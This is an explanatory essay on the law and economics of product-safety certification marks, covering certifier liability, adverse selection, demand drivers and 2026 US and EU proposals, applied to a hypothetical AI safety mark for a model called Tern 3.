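In January 1963, a soda-acid fire extinguisher exploded and injured Allen Hempstead while workers at a Virginia apartment complex were fighting a fire. It was labelled as tested to 500 pounds and inspected by Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). UL asked the court to dismiss the claim against it because it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation*, Steel (1967) refused. He found no earlier decision on whether a testing company could be liable, and relied on a general principle from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that principle, someone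 who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk.

UL's approval mattered in practice because the county required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let its fire officials rely on UL's listing when choosing suitable ones. But Steel was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, and for that purpose he assumed that UL had been negligent, which UL denied. UL also blamed the manufacturer for joining the metal parts badly. If so, this was another product that differed from the approved design.

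Steel said that careless approval increased the risk compared with careful approval, but UL could answer that the right comparison is with no approval at all. That answer is weaker when the product can't be installed in a building, or bought by a government, without the certifier's listing.

California had a similar case two years later. A Mrs Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped while wearing them and sued the publisher. According to Casebriefs' *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, a party who endorses a product for its own economic gain may be liable to a buyer who relied on the endorsement and was injured because the product wasn't as described. Courts have kept this rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a California court refused to apply it to a magazine that had only run an advertisement, and noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported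 decision in the state to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product.

The rule also requires physical injury. A later plaintiff complained that a seal on chicken falsely certified humane treatment. As the law firm Severson explains, she couldn't use *Hanberry* because the chicken hadn't hurt her. People can also sue a business for supplying careless information, but only if they belong to the limited group for whom the business supplied it. Her claim against the producer failed too. In a passage quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the trial judge said she had cited no case in which a producer that met a third party's standards was liable because somebody thought the standards lax.

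These limits would exclude many of the people a certified AI model might harm. If Tern 3 helps a criminal break into a company's network and steal money, the company has probably never seen the Loadline mark, and its loss is financial. If the attack shuts down a hospital and a patient dies, the *Restatement* principle might apply, because it protects third parties from physical harm. The family would still have to show that Loadline was careless, not just that a jailbreak existed.

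European courts have dealt with a much larger disaster, in which the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to put the CE mark on its implants. TÜV visited the company eight times over ten years, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or ordered tests of the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010.

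Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to do their job. The court left the question of compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. French courts disagreed with each other for years, until an appeal court in Paris ruled in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

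The duty to respond to evidence matters most for Loadline. A researcher who reports a jailbreak gives Loadline a reason to investigate. If Loadline ignores the report and somebody is hurt, the report will probably be the main evidence in the lawsuit. For the same reason, Board-Tech might have achieved more by sending its 48 switches to UL than by suing Eaton.

### What people infer from an AI label

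Unlike courts, buyers look at the mark rather than what it certifies. In 2023 a team led by Nicolas Scharowski interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a certification label for AI. In the survey, the label made people more willing to trust and use AI systems, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but did less for doubts about how well the system worked.

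People are therefore most likely to rely on a mark when a mistake would harm them most. This is worrying when the mark covers only three hazards.

A 2024 study led by Magdalena Wischnewski, by contrast, found that seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among people who already trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these least. The two studies may not conflict, since trust could depend on the label, the issuer and the kind of AI system. But an unknown certifier such as Loadline shouldn't expect a new symbol to raise trust much, and a famous certifier has more power to mislead.

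Several marks on one product could make it harder to judge what each one proves. Barron (2007), in *Creating Consumer Confidence or Confusion?*, describes how the United States went from one dominant electrical mark, UL's, to many certifiers, each with several marks. He doubted that the increase would necessarily benefit consumers, but his paper was a legal review and included no experiment. An AI product could already carry UL's mark for the product, Nemko's for the development process and a line about ISO/IEC 42001, and a buyer might take all three as evidence about the model.

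Loadline could test how people understand its mark before launching it. It could show one group the three bars alone, a second group the bars above "Safety Evaluated", and a third group the bars, those words and the short line naming the hazards. It would then ask each group whether the model might invent a legal citation, whether a child could safely use it, and whether anyone had tested the version on the page. If the third group answered no more accurately than the second, Loadline should rewrite the line or drop the words "Safety Evaluated". If it did neither, a competitor could run the same survey and supply the evidence that Board-Tech lacked.

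## Giving developers a reason to seek the mark

Clearer wording might help buyers understand the Loadline mark, but no developer has to apply for it. An applicant pays a fee, lets outsiders attack a copy of its model with the safeguards off, and may be refused. A developer that doesn't apply can still write "safety evaluated" in plain text for free.

Customers probably won't change that on their own. An efficient refrigerator lowers its owner's electricity bill, so buyers have a reason to look for the Energy Star label. But Loadline's three hazards mostly threaten people who aren't customers. A bank that uses Tern 3 to answer letters gains very little from knowing that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

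### Where UL and Energy Star get their demand

Manufacturers pay for the UL mark largely because others insist on it. Building codes and fire officials created that pressure in the cases about Eaton's switches and Hempstead's extinguisher. Many large retailers also won't stock electrical goods without a mark from UL or one of its competitors.

Energy Star gives manufacturers a financial reason to seek its label. Since 2005, federal law has required agencies, with some exceptions, to buy products that have the label or that the Department of Energy has designated as efficient. Many utilities also give customers a rebate on labelled appliances. These arrangements may not last, since the Congressional Research Service lists both the purchasing preferences and the incentives among the things Congress may reconsider.

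The label is also worth more when some products don't qualify. Energy Star typically reviews a category's requirements once labelled products reach half of sales, or about 35% for long-lived goods such as home appliances. A limit on help with biological weapons is different, because ideally every model would meet it. If every model did, the mark would not help any developer stand out, and developers would need another reason to keep paying for re-tests.

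### Amazon's ban on bad cables

Benson Leung's cable tests, which came shortly before USB-IF announced its authentication system, also changed what Amazon would sell. Leung posted his reviews on Amazon, where customers were choosing cables. One cable wouldn't charge his Chromebook Pixel laptop because it lacked a connection that tells a device what kind of cable it is, according to Business Insider's *A Google engineer spent months reviewing bad USB cables on Amazon*. Another destroyed the laptop.

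In March 2016 Leung noticed that Amazon's list of prohibited electronics now included USB-C cables and adapters "not compliant with standard specifications" issued by USB-IF. *Amazon Wants To Protect You From Dangerous USB-C Cables* (Meyer, 2016) quotes Leung welcoming the change and asking people to keep reporting bad cables.

Amazon banned USB cables that broke the specification but did not require certification, so a seller could obey the rule without sending a cable to a laboratory. The ban therefore created demand for conformance, and only indirectly for USB-IF's logo, which gives sellers a convenient way to answer a complaint.

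A researcher who published jailbreaks of uncertified models could put similar pressure on AI developers. This would work best for models sold through a marketplace, because the marketplace can remove a product against its maker's wishes.

### Who gains most from a lenient seal

A certifier that needs customers may make its mark easy to get, but this could attract mostly untrustworthy companies. Suppose a privacy seal costs $50,000 a year. A well-known shop that customers already trust might gain only $20,000 in extra sales from it, so it doesn't apply. An obscure shop with a bad reputation might gain $200,000, so it does. If the certifier checks very little, the seal ends up mostly on shops that people were right to avoid, a problem economists call adverse selection.

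A strict certifier can reverse the result. If the bad shop had to spend $500,000 cleaning up its business before it could pass, the seal would no longer be worth the cost. An honest but unknown shop, the one a seal ought to help, would still apply because it has nothing to clean up.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) tests for this pattern by comparing websites that had TRUSTe's privacy seal with other popular sites. It uses safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for things like unwanted software and junk email. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained among complex commercial sites alone. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did slightly better than average.

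In Edelman's figures, nearly 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but a visitor who took the seal as a reason to trust a site was, on average, slightly worse off than one who avoided sealed sites. The figures don't show that TRUSTe broke its own rules, because the seal concerned privacy practices, and a site could describe its junk email honestly in a privacy policy and still send it.

The same could happen with AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are well known and would gain less from a new mark than an unknown developer would. Many of Loadline's early applicants would probably be small companies, some of them excellent. If its limits were easy to meet, it would also attract developers whose models larger customers had already rejected.

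### How far reputation disciplines a certifier

The usual reply is that a certifier can't stay lenient for long, because its reputation is all it has to sell. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument about AI auditors and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out.

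Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012) uses the same case to argue the other side. Andersen had a great deal of reputation to lose and still failed to stop the fraud. Barnett lists similar failures by credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and by WorldCom's accountants, and he thinks they happen too regularly to be accidents.

His explanation is that a good reputation protects a certifier as well as disciplining it. Users won't leave after every mistake, because new certifiers lack a reputation and switching has a cost, two obstacles that Fromer also describes. The leading certifier can therefore save money on checking until its mark is only just better than users' alternatives, which are to try an unknown certifier, do the checking themselves or leave the market. It can't stop trying altogether, because then users would leave.

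On this view, the outside pressure that makes a mark worth having can also make its owner less careful. If a building code named a single certifier, manufacturers would have to keep using it even if it performed badly. The code could instead name a standard and accept several certifiers, but Barnett warns that easier entry can also lead certifiers to invest less in accuracy.

Barnett suggests looking at how certifiers are organised. Most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods have been non-profits or something similar, which limits how much their managers can gain by cutting corners. Almost all the leading financial certifiers had given up such structures in the years before the crisis. He doesn't think this justifies forcing certifiers to be non-profits, and one historical coincidence is weak evidence. The pattern only partly fits TRUSTe, which began missing reviews before it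 became for-profit in 2008.

### Insurers, public buyers and cloud platforms

Fire insurers paid for much of UL's early work, and "Underwriters" in its original name refers to them. Insurers are attractive allies for a certifier because they want strict tests, since they lose money when a certified product causes a fire. An insurer could charge a company less for cover if the company's AI products ran on models with the Loadline mark.

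Insurers set prices from past claims, however, and there are many more claims for house fires than for disasters caused by AI models. An insurer could learn fairly quickly whether certified models lead to fewer successful cyberattacks. It can't learn much about biological weapons that way, and it may exclude biological attacks from the policy. Insurers would therefore probably support the cyberattack and jailbreak tests much more than the pathogen tests.

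A government can require a mark in its contracts without passing a law binding everyone. Federal agencies already expect most of the cloud services they use to go through FedRAMP, a security authorisation programme. But a purchasing rule only helps if suppliers are able to earn the mark. In June 2025 an executive order called for rules requiring suppliers of connected consumer devices to carry the Cyber Trust Mark from January 2027, and more than a year later the mark still hadn't reached shops.

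A public buyer would also have to accept equivalents to Loadline, or a competing certifier would complain of favouritism. Developers can build special versions for governments, and if only those versions needed the mark, the public version might never go through the tests.

Cloud platforms are the closest equivalent to Amazon's cable shop. They could refuse to list uncertified models, rank certified ones higher or let customers filter for the mark. A filter would be the easiest to introduce, and a company's purchasing department could switch it on for all its staff. Given Radiant Burners, the platforms shouldn't agree with one another to ban uncertified models.

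### Fathom's state bills

Another possible reward is better protection in court. Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no money from corporations, has promoted this idea in several American states. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that the group modelled it on UL's certification of light bulbs. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess AI systems. Under the original proposal, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies that volunteered to meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety would get some protection from liability.

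The states have treated that bargain very differently:

| State | Where the proposal stands | What a verified developer gets in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, HB 628 | Had hearings in a House committee in March 2026 and was still there in May | A presumption that it isn't liable |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026, with a pilot due to start in October 2027 | "Evidentiary support", in Fathom's words |
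| California, SB 813 | Signed on September 9, 2026 | A court may take the audit into account |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Signed in April 2026, after legislators cut it down to a study | Nothing, even in the original version |

Ohio's bill offers developers the most. Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* that the bill's presumption applies to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. It applies only if a licensed body had verified the model for the risk that caused the injury and the verification was current at the time.

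Suppose an Ohio verifier had approved Tern 3's protections against use in cyberattacks, and a criminal then used a jailbreak to shut down a hospital with it and a patient died. The family would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had done something on a short list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction the verifier had ordered. They would also have to show that this caused the death. Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so evidence that a more careful developer would have found the jailbreak might not be enough.

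Protection like that is most valuable to the developers most likely to be sued, so adverse selection returns. The bill tries to prevent this by controlling the verifiers. They must be independent of the AI industry, and the state's attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved causes material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, though the attorney general may give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a strong reason to be strict, but also to avoid licences covering the most dangerous hazards or to argue that a model it approved wasn't to blame.

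The reward may not attract many developers soon. Ohio's Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term, because the technology is new.

California's law started from a similar idea and ended up much weaker. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so an injured person could presumably use a bad report against the developer. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the state must publish a notice that it isn't endorsing any AI system.

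The law also covers a different kind of checking from Loadline's. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. This is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to an attempt to jailbreak a model. A verifier may charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The state has until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria for verifiers.

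A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters. The Transparency Coalition says the law bars unregistered companies from offering AI audits, so Loadline might have to register in California if its tests count as audits.

Connecticut's pilot would approve up to five verifiers and run until March 2031. Fathom describes the state as setting the safety goals and says verified companies will earn a "trusted seal of approval". But according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each prospective verifier proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, which the Department of Consumer Protection considers when choosing verifiers. Five verifiers could have five definitions, and a developer could pick the easiest to meet. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot, and they should compare how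 often each verifier refuses a developer.

The original version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have licensed verifiers without giving developers any legal protection. The version that became law has a legislative commission study whether such a system is feasible. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

### Objections to the state bills

Business groups opposed an earlier version of California's bill, which would have had a seven-member commission write standards. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the voluntary standards would become compulsory in practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis.

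Legislators dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers bring expertise, but they could also use their position to harm rivals, which violated antitrust law in the Hydrolevel case.

In their complaints about AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology trade groups had also called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They have a financial interest in saying so, but groups that favour outside assessment have similar worries. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If a court gave a developer legal protection based on such an evaluation, it would be trusting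 the evaluation more than many evaluators do.

A voluntary scheme also leaves a gap for the worst hazards, because a reckless developer can decline the legal benefit and release its model anyway.

### The CE marking

The European Union's CE marking is widely used because makers can't legally sell many kinds of product there without it. The mark is the maker's own declaration that the product meets the EU's legal requirements, and in many cases nobody else has checked.

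Under the EU's AI Act, the CE marking applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some used for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, checking its quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act. It then signs a declaration and adds the marking.

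Providers mainly need an outside assessor, called a notified body, for remote biometric identification and similar systems when they haven't fully applied official European standards or none exist. They also need one for AI in a product, such as many medical devices, that already requires outside assessment under other EU laws. The notified body's number then appears beside the letters CE, so an informed buyer can tell that an outside body assessed the system. An online system can carry a digital marking that is easy to reach from its interface.

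The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, because technical standards that providers would rely on weren't ready.

Tern 3 couldn't carry the CE marking as a general-purpose model. Developers of such models have separate obligations, and those with the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but meeting these obligations doesn't earn a CE marking. A company that built a hiring tool on Tern 3 would put the marking on the tool.

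Demand for the CE marking is as strong as it can be, but for most AI systems it involves no more outside checking than Energy Star did when it certified a petrol-powered alarm clock. Loadline's tests are strict, but no customer has to ask for them.

### Who may evaluate under the federal proposals

Congress could solve Loadline's problem by requiring outside evaluation. It would then have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and the 2026 proposals differ on this.

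The strictest proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) dates their discussion draft to June 4. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier to check them twice a year. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the verifiers, set their conflict-of-interest rules and suspend those that break them.

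*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the draft, argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of doing the testing itself because the necessary tests don't exist yet. It accepts voluntary schemes for everyday risks but argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for participation to be optional. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block the release.

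A week after the draft, Anthropic published a framework. Quartz (2026) reports that it would require developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator" with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and could publish its disagreements. The framework also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators, and pay them from public or pooled funds so that no single developer could cut off an evaluator's income.

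Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. Loadline's first standard covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons.

By October, Anthropic's proposal no longer included licensing. Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and the bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the part that would override some state laws wasn't worded precisely enough and promised to rewrite it.

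The case against licensing evaluators is reasonable. Only a few teams can test the most capable models well, and a slow licensing office could keep good teams out for a year or more. An academic group that is excellent at finding jailbreaks may not want to do the paperwork. But without a licence or some other check on evaluators, a developer could hire the one least likely to find problems and still obey the law.

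Other bills may overtake both. In July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. In September, Semafor's sources thought that only a bill Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing had a chance of passing before 2027.

A law that required licensed evaluators would give Loadline plenty of work if it got a licence and the government accepted its reports. Developers would want a single round of tests to both satisfy the law and earn the mark. If the law let anyone evaluate, a developer could comply more cheaply with another evaluator and truthfully write "independently evaluated as required by federal law". Most buyers would probably find that more impressive than Loadline's mark.
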